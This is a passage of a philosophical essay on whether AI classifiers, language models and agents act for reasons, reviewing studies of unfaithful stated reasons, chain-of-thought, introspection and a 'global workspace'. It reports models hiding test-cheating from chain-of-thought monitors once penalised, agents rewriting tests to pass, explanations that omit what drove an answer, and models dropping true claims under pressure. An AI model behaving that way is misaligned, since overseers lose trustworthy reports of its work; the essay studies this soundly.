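Joris Graff argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that Zerilli and Baum et al. are wrong, whichever of two kinds of theory about reason explanations we accept. On the first kind, such an explanation cites causes or dispositions, and on the second, it interprets a decision by showing what made it seem good to the person who made it.

Even if reason explanations cite causes or dispositions, a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude. A dermatologist, for example, takes a mole's irregular border to count in favour of calling it malignant. Graff finds it unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude.

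It may be just as unclear how neurons firing in the dermatologist's brain could amount to one, but she has many dispositions that the classifier lacks. She would look again if someone told her that the irregularity was a smudge on the lens, order a biopsy, and object if a colleague ignored the border. Taking something as a reason plausibly consists largely in being disposed to do such things. The classifier is disposed only to produce a label, and a note saying that the lens was dirty would not change that label. So Graff seems right about the classifier, but this is because it has too few dispositions, not because dispositions could never be enough.

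If reason explanations are interpretations, whoever gives one must be able to answer further questions about why the decision seemed right to the decision-maker. This requires a decision-maker with concerns and beliefs that we can recognise. If we ask why it matters whether the mole is malignant, the dermatologist can say that the patient might die without an operation, but any answer we give for the classifier will be about what matters to the hospital.

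It isn't even clear that the classifier has reached a verdict about moles. Suppose the technician accidentally swaps the words that the program displays for its two possible outputs. Moles with irregular borders now come out as "benign", although the program processes the photographs exactly as before. If the displayed word is the classifier's verdict, the classifier now treats an irregular border as a reason to think a mole harmless. If a dermatologist's secretary typed "benign" instead of "malignant" in a letter, the dermatologist would still think the mole was malignant and would correct the letter.

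Graff concludes that causal explanations suit these systems better, and that talk of reasons may lead people to rely on the systems too much. A doctor who hears that the classifier's *reason* was the mole's irregular border might assume that it had allowed for the patient's scratching.

### Systems that pursue goals

Graff's argument is about classifiers, and some newer systems do much more. Suppose the third firm replaces its language model with an *agent*, a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as email and a web browser. The firm asks it to find someone who can run a team of twelve from June. The agent opens the applicant's CV, finds that the second page won't load, and asks her for another copy. When none arrives, it looks for the page on her website, reads that she headed a department for three years, and invites her to an interview.

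We can answer several questions about the agent that we could not answer about the classifier. The agent wrote to the applicant because the missing page might show management experience, which mattered because the job is to manage people. These answers refer to a goal that the agent pursued first by one means and then by another. Its response to the missing page also depended on what else it had found, since it would presumably not have written if the first page had already listed enough experience. This is roughly what Hurley required of the rat at the lever.

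We run out of answers sooner for the agent than we would for Ruth. If we ask why anyone should fill the post at all, we can only say that the firm gave the agent this task. But Ruth's firm gave her the task too, and that doesn't mean she has no reason for reading CVs. The important difference is that Ruth cares about other things and might refuse the task or resign because of them. Her reasons are therefore part of a much richer life, but the rat hardly has reasons of that kind either.

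A harder question is whether the agent really has the goal. Goldstein and Levinstein say this depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation of them is that they promote goals. In 2024 they thought models' behaviour in games was suggestive but not decisive. An agent that keeps to one goal through several obstacles provides more of the evidence they wanted. If it dropped the goal whenever someone reworded the instructions, we would need another explanation for its behaviour.

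*Against Coercion* gives an argument that applies even to models without tools. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. If a friend asks what you think of her mediocre novel, you can't be both perfectly honest and perfectly encouraging, so you look for a compromise. According to the paper, no fixed rule could tell a model how to do this in every conversation. This argument is better than the one from tracking what users want, because the model has to balance considerations against one another. If the friend is also about to spend her savings on printing 5,000 copies, a good model will probably be blunter, as it should.

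The paper sets too low a standard, though. It counts a system as weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. This leaves out Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the agent recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense to other people. A model that became blunter when the friend mentioned her savings, but not when she mentioned a mortgage, would pass the paper's test but fail Fischer and Ravizza's. Many models would probably pass both tests in ordinary conversations, but one would have to vary the details to find out.

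The paper also asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own. In animals, the ability to start acting came before the ability to reason, but it seems possible for a language model to reason well and do nothing until someone prompts it. The reason to be blunt about the novel is, after all, a fact about the friend's savings, and that fact can lead a model to be blunt only if the model has an aim that the fact bears on.

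### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models have any such aims. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models lack. On their view, when the model prints "no management experience", it hasn't, strictly speaking, said anything, so it hasn't stated a reason.

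Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, thinks it is a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, as everyone else can see, so her listeners think she means sports equipment. Most people would still judge what she said to be false. They conclude that her intention, not the obvious interpretation, fixes what "bat" means here. They extend this beyond ambiguous words, because any sound could have meant something else and a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" means one thing in Toronto and can mean another in London.

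They don't require speakers to think about conventions. The intention can be *implicit*. It is enough that Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and that the first of these explains why she said "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several arguments that language models lack even this:

- The program that divides text into tokens selects frequent strings of characters, which need not be meaningful units.
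- The program gives "bat" the same numerical code whichever sort of bat the text is about.
- Training teaches a model only which tokens tend to follow which.
- An element of chance affects which token comes next, so a model may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

The argument about the numerical code is mistaken, or at least incomplete. Only a token's first list of numbers is the same wherever the token occurs. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the lists in later layers carry information about context. The later lists for "bat" in "the cricketer dropped his bat" and "the cave was home to a bat" will therefore differ, and the difference can affect what the model writes next. These differing lists look at least a little like the two concepts that explain Sita's choice of words.

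Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that we could interpret a model's lists of numbers in infinitely many ways. But the same is true of the activity in Sita's brain. They hold that her implicit beliefs represent things because parts of her internal system correspond to those things and vary systematically with them. So whether models represent anything depends partly on what researchers find inside them.

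Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second program to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This accuracy alone doesn't show that Othello-GPT represents the board, because the second program might have computed the position from a record of the moves. So the researchers altered the activations that seemed to encode a square, and Othello-GPT's moves changed to suit the altered board. Othello-GPT also did equally well in games with an opening that the researchers had left out of its training.

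This is good evidence that a system trained only to predict the next token can learn to represent what the tokens are about, at least when the subject is as simple as a board game. It isn't evidence that Othello-GPT wants to win. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal representations but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires, which also involve dispositions to act.

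They also point out that meaning and mind are separate questions. Someone with perfectly good beliefs might read out French sentences without knowing what they mean, and it may also be possible to have meaning without the right sort of mind. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that a model's words inherit their meaning from the people who wrote its training data, much as a student who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano can refer to him with a name she found on a website. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Kripke, that she must at least intend to use the name as others do. If she names her aardvark "Napoleon", she isn't talking about the emperor. But even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model could print a meaningful reason without having that reason, like the temp who copied Ruth's words.

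Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, are more willing to attribute beliefs and desires to models. They think this is reasonable unless we have a special reason to think appearances are misleading, because we would do the same for a pen-pal we had never met. The mistakes that models make don't always provide such a reason. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters, so this is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make odd mistakes too. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's Ark.

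Critics also object that a model sounds thoughtful only because it learned from what thoughtful people wrote. Grzankowski and colleagues don't find this decisive, and they seem right, since where a model's behaviour came from doesn't settle what now produces it. But this training makes fluent conversation weaker evidence of a mind in a language model than in a pen-pal. Grzankowski and colleagues' claim is also modest, since they regard belief and desire as fairly undemanding states and recommend more caution about felt experience.

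### Sampling and endorsing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, accepts that we can judge a model's outputs right or wrong, but denies that the model endorses or disavows any of them. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another justify breaking one. According to Keshet, it can't reconcile these outputs or treat either as its own view. Keshet says the same of models that write out their reasoning. They may generate several lines of argument, but a program selects among them by probability, consistency or an external score, not by recognising that one argument is better.

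Keshet is clearly right that picking a token at random isn't making a choice, but a system that picks tokens at random may still make choices. If chance determines whether Ruth writes "unsuitable" or "not suitable", she has still rejected the applicant for a reason. Developers can make a model pick the most probable token every time, and nobody thinks this would settle whether it has reasons, because that depends on how the probabilities came about.

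Keshet says that a machine's outputs come from statistical patterns "rather than reasons-responsive control". This assumes that the two exclude each other. Ruth responds to reasons through the electrical activity in her brain, even though a complete account of that activity wouldn't mention reasons. Keshet's answer to *functionalism*, the theory that something is a mental state because of its causal role, has a similar weakness. He replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs isn't enough for a system's states to mean anything to it. But functionalists care about what happens between input and output, so they would want to know whether something inside the model does the job that Ruth's belief about the CV does in her.

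Keshet mainly discusses moral responsibility, and he may well be right that it requires an agent who can regard an action as her own. But having a reason requires less. Huckleberry Finn has a reason that he refuses to endorse, and the rat has reasons though it doesn't endorse anything. To show that models have no reasons at all, Keshet would need to defend something like Korsgaard's view, that we act for a reason only by endorsing it, against these examples.

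### What counts as a mistake

Keshet observes that when a thermometer shows the wrong temperature, it is malfunctioning, not mistaken. If the same is true of the classifier, it can't have good or bad reasons for its labels. Training may seem to make the classifier capable of being mistaken, because its developers compared its outputs with biopsy results and adjusted it until the two usually matched, which gave it a standard that it can fail to meet.

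But this standard applies to labels, not reasons. If the training photographs of malignant moles usually contained rulers, responding to rulers produced correct labels, and training strengthened that response. When the classifier labels a harmless mole beside a ruler malignant, the label is wrong, but it comes from the response that training strengthened. A score that depends only on the label can't distinguish a classifier that labels moles correctly because of their borders from one that does so because of the ruler. Hornischer and Leitgeb's extra training wouldn't distinguish them either, because it rewards an output neuron for supporting the correct label, whatever the neuron is responding to.

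Even the standard for judging a language model's outputs is in dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. By that standard, a model is right to repeat a popular misconception wherever people usually would. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that keeping track of the world can be a means to predicting text. In a model that predicts moves in a board game, for example, training would then select internal states because they represent the board. A state that represented a black square as white would be in error even if the predicted move happened to be legal.

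Prediction is also only the first stage of training. In later stages, developers commonly have a model generate answers and reinforce those that score well, contrary to Keshet's claim that developers don't use sampling in training. The score may come from people's ratings, or from an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a computer program works. The standard that training sets is therefore the truth for sums, but whatever the raters liked for decisions to reject job applicants.

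In all these cases, somebody else sets the standard and applies it. Unlike a thermometer, an agent can apply a standard to its own work. It may write a program, run it, find that it crashes, and rewrite the part that caused the crash. It then treats the first version as a failure, as the crow Betty did with her straight wire. We can also find out which standard it is applying. If the agent gets its program through the tests by fixing the program, it may be trying to write one that works, but if it rewrites the tests, it is only trying to pass. An agent that can get things wrong by a standard it applies itself comes much closer than the classifier to having bad reasons.

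### Whose reason it would be

Even if a language model rejects an applicant for a reason, it is unclear what has that reason. The candidates include the computer, the model's *weights* (the settings that training produced), the particular conversation, and the character the model writes as, usually a helpful assistant.

The computer is a poor candidate, because it may be running many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move between computers. The weights are a better candidate, since they determine how the model responds to CVs in general. But they are the same before and after the model reads this CV, and they contain nothing about this applicant. Goldstein and Levinstein think that a model's activations, rather than its weights, represent the world, because activations are temporary and belong to a particular calculation. The weights are more like Ruth's training as a recruiter,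 which helps to explain why she cares about management experience but isn't her reason for rejecting anyone.

*Against Coercion* therefore follows work by Beckmann and Butlin in favouring the *virtual instance*, the process that runs through a single conversation. As the model produces each token, it draws on what it has already calculated about earlier ones, so information about the CV on the first line can still influence the verdict a page later. This gives the instance some of the continuity that a person has from one moment to the next.

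But a conversation can divide in a way that people usually don't. If a recruiter asks the model to answer again, it starts from the same text and may invite the applicant it just rejected. We then have two instances with a common past and different verdicts. This is strange, but we can still say why each reached its verdict. If Ruth split in two, and one Ruth rejected the applicant while the other invited her, each Ruth would have her own reason.

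The assistant character seems a natural choice because it is what people talk to, and it is much the same from one conversation to the next. But a character can have reasons that nobody really has. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful, but neither Shakespeare nor the actor has that reason. If the assistant is a character in that sense, then "it rejected her because she had no management experience" is true only within a story, even though a real applicant has lost a job. To avoid this, we would have to say that the instance actually works the way someone with those reasons would, rather than merely portraying an assistant who has them. The reasons would then belong to the instance, and the character would be a description of the instance.

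The answer may depend on how long the reason has to last. A system can read a CV and reject the applicant within one conversation, but an agent that works for weeks may use hundreds of separate instances, each starting from notes that earlier ones left. Suppose one instance reads the CV and writes "no management experience", and another sees only the note and sends the rejection. The second instance may have a reason, as Helen would if she rejected someone on Ruth's word. Whether the agent as a whole has a reason depends on how closely the instances work together. If the first instance later finds the missing page but nothing corrects the note, the agent is better described as several things that respond to reasons than as one.

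## What experiments show about the reasons language models give

Suppose that the model at the third firm did have a reason for rejecting the applicant, or at least that something in her CV led it to reject her. The words "no management experience" may still misreport what that was. Three separate questions arise about those words:

1. Did the stated reason affect the output? If the CV had shown management experience, would the model have invited her?
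2. Did the model have access to what produced the output, or did it print a reason that recruiters often give?
3. Can the model revise the output when someone refutes the reason, for example by uploading the second page of the CV?

The answers can differ. A model might reject people for lacking management experience and give that reason correctly, but only because it is the usual one. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain themselves this way. A model might also reverse its decision as soon as anyone objects, even though the stated reason had never affected the decision.

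### The basic test

The simplest experiment on the first question is to change the feature that the model cited and count how often the verdict changes. In an example with invented numbers, a tester collects 200 rejections of applicants who have never managed anyone. The model cited the lack of management experience in 100 of them and something else, such as a missing qualification, in the other 100. She runs each CV again unchanged, then with an irrelevant line about singing in a choir, and then with a line about five years of managing a team instead.

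| Change to the CV | Flips among the 100 that cited management | Flips among the 100 that cited something else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Five years in a choir | 8 | 8 |
| Five years of management | 40 | 15 |

The first row shows how often the model changes its verdict by chance. The second shows how often it does so because the tester has added a line, whatever its content. The tester subtracts the second row from the third to estimate the effect of the cited feature, which gives 32 percentage points in the first column and 7 in the second. If both columns had shown 32 points, the result would have been evidence that the model favors applicants with management experience, but not that its stated reasons identify the applicants whose rejection depended on it.

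Real models also change their verdicts for no good reason. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts that people had described on Reddit, and asked who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts. This is no more than chance, since 4 to 13 per cent of verdicts varied even when the text stayed the same. But retelling the same conflict from a different point of view flipped 24.3 per cent. Without the second row of the table, a tester could easily attribute flips to a stated reason when any rewriting would have caused them.

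It can also be hard to change only one feature. *LIBERTy* (2026), a set of test cases for explanations of language models, includes invented CVs in which gender affects an applicant's quality only through education and work experience. Changing only "he" to "she" in such a CV tests whether the model reacts to the word. To test how the verdict would differ if the applicant had been a woman, an experimenter must also change whatever in her education and work experience would have been different.

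Even a well-controlled test can miss a reason if something else in the CV, such as the lack of a required licence, was also enough for a rejection.

### Supplying what was missing

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a test of this kind. The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions about films and people, each with a short profile. A model chose an answer, then named another candidate it had ruled out and the fact missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked the question again. For comparison, he added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. He also tried both sentences on a third candidate that the model hadn't mentioned.

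In one case, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had to choose which film's director died later, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to that profile giving 2010 as the year the director died, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. It didn't switch when Rastogi added the irrelevant sentence instead, or put either sentence in another film's profile.

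So the stated reason apparently affected the model's answer. But it was a bad reason, because the question wasn't about *The Hole in the Wall*, and no fact about the film's director could make it the right answer. The model responded to the consideration it cited, but not to what would have counted in favour of choosing the film.

The results over many questions are less clear. Rastogi tested six models. Three of them, given four candidates per question, produced 387 usable items. In 25 of these, the model switched to the rejected candidate after the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence, and in 7 the reverse happened. This difference was still statistically significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons, and it remained when he left out any one of the three models. With the other three models the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.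 When he gave the first three models six candidates, the counts were 32 and 15, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

He had designed the experiment mainly to find out whether the missing fact would also help a candidate that the model had not mentioned. In the main run, it did so in 17 items against 6, but this difference didn't survive the correction either. His strongest result has nothing to do with the content of the reasons. In the run with six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence switched the model's choice to the rejected candidate in 36 items when it appeared only in that candidate's profile, and to the third candidate in 9 items when it appeared only in the third candidate's. The candidate rejected in a model's stated reasons is often its second choice, and perhaps almost any disturbance can tip the model towards it.

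The added facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences. Among the third of items where the two were closest in fluency, the effect of the missing fact was weaker and no longer significant. Rastogi concludes that we still don't know whether the stated reason caused the original decision. His results are decent evidence that, at least in a few small models, the stated reason sometimes matters to a new decision but usually isn't enough to change it.

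He also found in a pilot study that about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing. Those complaints may still have influenced what the model did. Ruth's reason was also false when she overlooked the second page, but it was still her reason.

### Inferring the reason from many choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared what models said had mattered with what seemed to have mattered over hundreds of choices. Their study resembles the one in which Morris and colleagues asked people about the homes they had chosen. The problems concerned drugs, public policies and software, and each offered two options. The researchers rated each drug, for example, low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model picked one option and named the attribute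 that had mattered most. The researchers tested four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each with and without extended reasoning before the answer.

They then worked out how much weight each model gave to each attribute, using the formula

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Here p is the probability that the model picks option A, and each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on one attribute, from −2 to 2. The b's are the weights that best fit the model's choices on 400 practice problems in each subject. For example, take invented weights of 1.2 for efficacy and 0.4 for durability. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on durability, efficacy contributes 1.2 towards choosing A and durability contributes 0.8. If the formula predicts A, efficacy counts as the main driver of the choice.

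On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute a model named matched the one inferred to have driven its choice only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because when two attributes matter almost equally, it makes little difference which one the model names. The model and the formula disagreed 42.0 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11.0 per cent of the time where they were furthest apart.

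The formula describes a model's tendencies over many problems, so it might be wrong about a particular choice. To test this, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the named attribute and the inferred driver differed, and removed one or the other from the problem. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0 per cent. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the models' choices also varied when the researchers repeated a problem or reordered its attributes. But the difference suggests that the formula identified what the choice depended on more often than the model did.

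When the researchers replaced durability with packaging symmetry, the models named packaging symmetry in only 0.3 per cent of cases, so they weren't just naming attributes at random. Their reasons were usually sensible, and in many cases accurate, but we would also expect sensible reasons from something that had no access to its own decision.

The researchers also started a fresh session with the same model and asked it to score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. The fresh session identified the inferred driver 61.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the model that had just chosen. In the human study, observers who saw all of someone's choices were less accurate than the person who had made them. The comparison is imperfect because the fresh session used the same model, with the same tendencies, whereas the observers were different people. Still, the experiment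 found no sign that making a choice gave these models special knowledge of why they had made it.

Freedman and Toni say that the models have "superficial beliefs", meaning stable patterns of behaviour that the models can only partly report. They tested fairly small models on artificial choices with a few neatly labelled attributes. A CV contains hundreds of features, many of which nobody would think to put in a formula.

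### Reasons written before the answer

A chain of thought comes before the verdict and so can influence it, unlike a reason given afterwards, but it can still leave out something that affected the verdict. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, or told them that the user suspected a certain answer was right. The models often switched to the suggested answer, and on one set of tasks accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In their chains of thought, the models gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern in the examples or the user's suggestion.

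Leaving out the suggestion doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. The suggestion may have led the model to write a bad argument, which may then have led it to the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in the same year by cutting the chain of thought short or inserting mistakes, and checking whether the answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others, so whether a model relies on its written reasoning depends partly on whether it can do the task without it.

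Developers later trained *reasoning models*, which reason at length before answering. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, repeated Turpin's kind of test on these models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was C, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both did better than the earlier models, but someone reading the chain of thought would usually not have learned why the model gave its answer. The questions were short, though, and a model can use a hint without writing anything down. It is less able to leave out steps in a long calculation if it needs to write them down to reach the answer.

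Developers care about this because they use other programs to check chains of thought for misconduct. In 2025 OpenAI reported that a model it was training to write software sometimes wrote that it was going to cheat on the tests. When the researchers penalised it for writing this, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Later that year, the company's paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitors were much more effective when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers.

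These reports are encouraging evidence that the text is *informative*, which is weaker than being faithful. Helen might learn from Ruth's notes that Ruth was hostile to an applicant, even if the notes gave the wrong reason for the rejection. OpenAI was also testing its own models, and its findings may not hold for later ones, especially if training has penalised some kinds of reasoning.

A more precise method is to stop a chain of thought at a certain sentence and generate the rest many times, with and without that sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) applied this to a model that was deciding which applicants to interview for a mid-level IT job. Sentences about parts of the CV unrelated to IT tended to lower the applicant's chances, even "They're bilingual in English and Spanish," which a reader would probably take as a point in the applicant's favor. So even when a sentence in the chain affects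 the decision, we can't assume that it has the effect its meaning suggests.

Reasoning before the answer may still make the stated reason more accurate. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the two GPT-5 models and Qwen named the inferred driver more often with extended reasoning than without it, on all three subjects. On software, for instance, GPT-5-nano's rate rose from 36.8 to 55.2 per cent. Ministral named the driver less often on all three, but the researchers had to use a different version of it for extended reasoning, so the reasoning may not have caused the decline.

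### Injected thoughts

None of these experiments looks inside the model. To find out whether a model has access to its own states, a researcher has to know what those states are, and one way to know is to put them there. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in the experiments that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. They go roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a text written in capitals and on the same text in ordinary type, and record its internal activations each time.
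2. Subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference is a pattern that stands, roughly, for the concept of capital letters.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
4. On some trials, add the pattern to its activations. On the others, add nothing.

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported noticing an injected thought and named the right concept. It did so in only about a fifth of the trials, even when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best place and strength. But it reported the injection before it had printed anything about capitals, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output, as someone might infer that he is angry from hearing himself shout. Lindsey warns that the rest of the model's description of the experience may have been made up.

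Another of his experiments is closer to choice blindness. He asked the model for a word, but made its reply begin with an unrelated one, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it more often accepted the word as its own and invented an explanation. So the model apparently used its earlier activations, and not just the text of the conversation, to judge whether it had intended the word. It was also easy to fool, and its explanations for choosing "bread" were no better than those of people who defended a photograph they had rejected.

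Critics have asked whether the model detects the injection at all. An injection might instead disturb the model and make it more likely to say yes to any question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a forced choice, in which the model must print 1 for no injection or 2 for an injection. Half the trials contain an injection, so a model that always printed 2 would be right half the time. Only a difference between its answers with and without an injection would be evidence of detection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) adds control questions that have nothing to do with introspection. Injections also shifted the model's answers to these questions, but by less, which suggests that disturbance explains only part of the effect.

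A model that names an injected concept may not have noticed the injection, because injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to print "bread" in almost any context, including in answer to a question about injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore scores separately whether the model says it noticed an injection and whether it also links that injection to the right word. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that a model's ability to detect injections doesn't depend on what they are about. If so, a model might be able to tell that something is odd without being able to tell what. Owen was in much the same position with his bad feeling about the applicant.

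A model might also have more access than its answers reveal. In *Latent Introspection*, researchers injected a concept into a model while it read some text, and stopped the injection before asking about it. To answer correctly, the model had to use traces of the injection that remained in its record of the earlier text. Its most likely answer was "no" whether or not a concept had been injected. But the right answer was detectable in its intermediate layers, and with some wordings of the question the model reached 84.0 per cent accuracy. So a model's denial that it noticed anything isn't strong evidence that the information was unavailable to it.

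Together, these experiments are reasonable evidence that some models can sometimes report something about their own activations. This is relevant to access consciousness, which is defined partly by whether information is available for report. It is not very relevant to felt experience, because a model, like Block's superblindsight patient, might report something without experiencing it. The injection experiments don't distinguish a model that feels an odd thought from one that only registers an odd pattern.

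The experiments also don't directly address the second question about the applicant. Lindsey injected a single concept, made it unusually strong, and asked the model about it directly. When a model reads a CV, hundreds of features influence its activations at once, each at its ordinary strength. To report its reason, the model would have to identify which of these features made the difference. A model that can detect an injected concept may still be unable to do this.

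### A workspace in the middle layers

Anthropic's researchers have also looked for the states that a model *can* report. In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the idea from the *global workspace* theory of human consciousness, which holds that most of the brain's processing is automatic and separate, but a small part of its information becomes available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe this information, control it and use it in deliberate reasoning, but can't do the same with the processing that keeps them upright.

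To find something similar in a model, the researchers built a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) says the tool measures how internal activations affect what the model eventually prints, averaged over many contexts. If slightly strengthening a certain pattern of activations usually makes the model more likely to mention Paris later, the lens links that pattern to "Paris", even in a conversation where the model hasn't mentioned Paris and perhaps never will. The lens thus picks out what the activations are "poised to verbalize".

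That is almost exactly Block's definition of access, down to his word "poised". If being poised is a disposition, as Stoljar thinks, averaging over many contexts is a sensible way to look for it, because a disposition concerns what a state tends to do, not just what it did on one occasion.

MindBlog reports that the states the lens finds, which the researchers call the *J-space*, have all five properties they looked for in a workspace. The model's ability to report these states isn't very surprising, since the lens selects them for their effect on the model's output. The more important claim is that the model also uses them flexibly and in reasoning, because a state could have helped produce a word and done nothing else. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, the concepts a model is ready to report are also the ones it reasons with.

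The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, commented on Anthropic's report at the company's invitation. Their *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) locates the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers. They say the report was still changing while they discussed it with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. This probably improved the research, but it means they were not fully independent reviewers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, which other people can inspect. This is useful, but it is much less than an independent test of all five properties in a large model.

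If the J-space is what the researchers think it is, we could sometimes check a stated reason against it. If the concept of management experience is in the J-space while the model reads the CV, and removing it there turns the rejection into an invitation, that would be good evidence that the consideration affected the verdict and that the model could report it. If instead the applicant's postcode influenced the verdict through processing outside the J-space, the model would be like the shopper who preferred the stockings on the right. Its stated reason could be sincere, in whatever sense a model can be sincere, but inaccurate. We can't tell from the existence of a workspace which of these happens more often.

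The result also doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, as Hugging Face's article points out. The workspace theory explains how information becomes available for report and reasoning. To conclude that a system with a workspace has subjective experiences, one must add that such availability is all there is to experience, or that the two always go together. Some scientists and philosophers believe this, but others think that a system could have a workspace and feel nothing, as Block said of his robot. Showing that Claude has a workspace can't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept that it has one.

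### When the reason turns out to be false

There is less evidence on the third question. Rastogi gave the model a fact that contradicted its complaint, but he asked each question again in a new conversation, so the model never saw that it had made the complaint. He therefore tested whether a different profile leads to a different choice, which is a form of reasons-responsiveness, rather than whether a model takes back what it said.

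In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly try to make a computer program run faster, with GPT-5.2 as a check on the results. In each round, the model read measurements of the program, stated a hypothesis about what was slowing it down, chose a change, and saw the result. If the model learned from refuted hypotheses, it should have done better when it could see more of its earlier attempts. Its average success rate was higher with five earlier attempts in view than with three, but it fell from 33.3 per cent with five to 20.0 per cent with ten.

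Chacón Sartori infers that language models are "one-shot reasoners", which don't really learn from feedback. These figures are weak evidence for that. When the model saw ten attempts instead of five, its success rate fell from 50 per cent to zero on one program but rose from zero to 40 per cent on another. People also sometimes do worse when they are given more to read.

Sokol and colleagues found that models gave up true claims under pressure that contained no evidence against them. A model that changes its verdict after seeing the second page of the CV may therefore be responding to the page, or merely to being challenged. A good experiment would compare three follow-ups in the same conversation: a document that refutes the reason, an irrelevant document, and a complaint with no document.

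### Whether the reasons are a basis for anything

Chacón Sartori's main argument is that models' actions lack proper basing. He compared two tasks. When the model tried to speed up programs, its changes helped 72 per cent of the time, but its hypotheses about why they would help matched the measurements only 41 per cent of the time. For example, it proposed to speed up one program by reducing cache misses, which happen when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran about 1 per cent faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. When the model adjusted the settings for training a small neural network, its diagnoses were right 90 per cent of the time, but its changes helped only 60 per cent of the time.

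In the first task, he says, the model succeeded despite its explanations. In the second, good explanations didn't lead to success. He concludes that the model doesn't act on its explanations in either task. He contrasts the model with a craftsman who knows from experience where to strike the chisel but can't say why. On this view the model is the opposite of Owen, since it always has an explanation but is never guided by it.

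The experiments don't support this conclusion, because they test whether the explanations were true of the program and the network, not whether the model acted on them. Othello killed Desdemona because he believed she was unfaithful, even though she wasn't. Similarly, a model may choose a change because it expects fewer cache misses, even if the program speeds up for some other reason. The second task has the same problem. A doctor may correctly diagnose an infection and prescribe an antibiotic because of that diagnosis, even if the patient doesn't recover.

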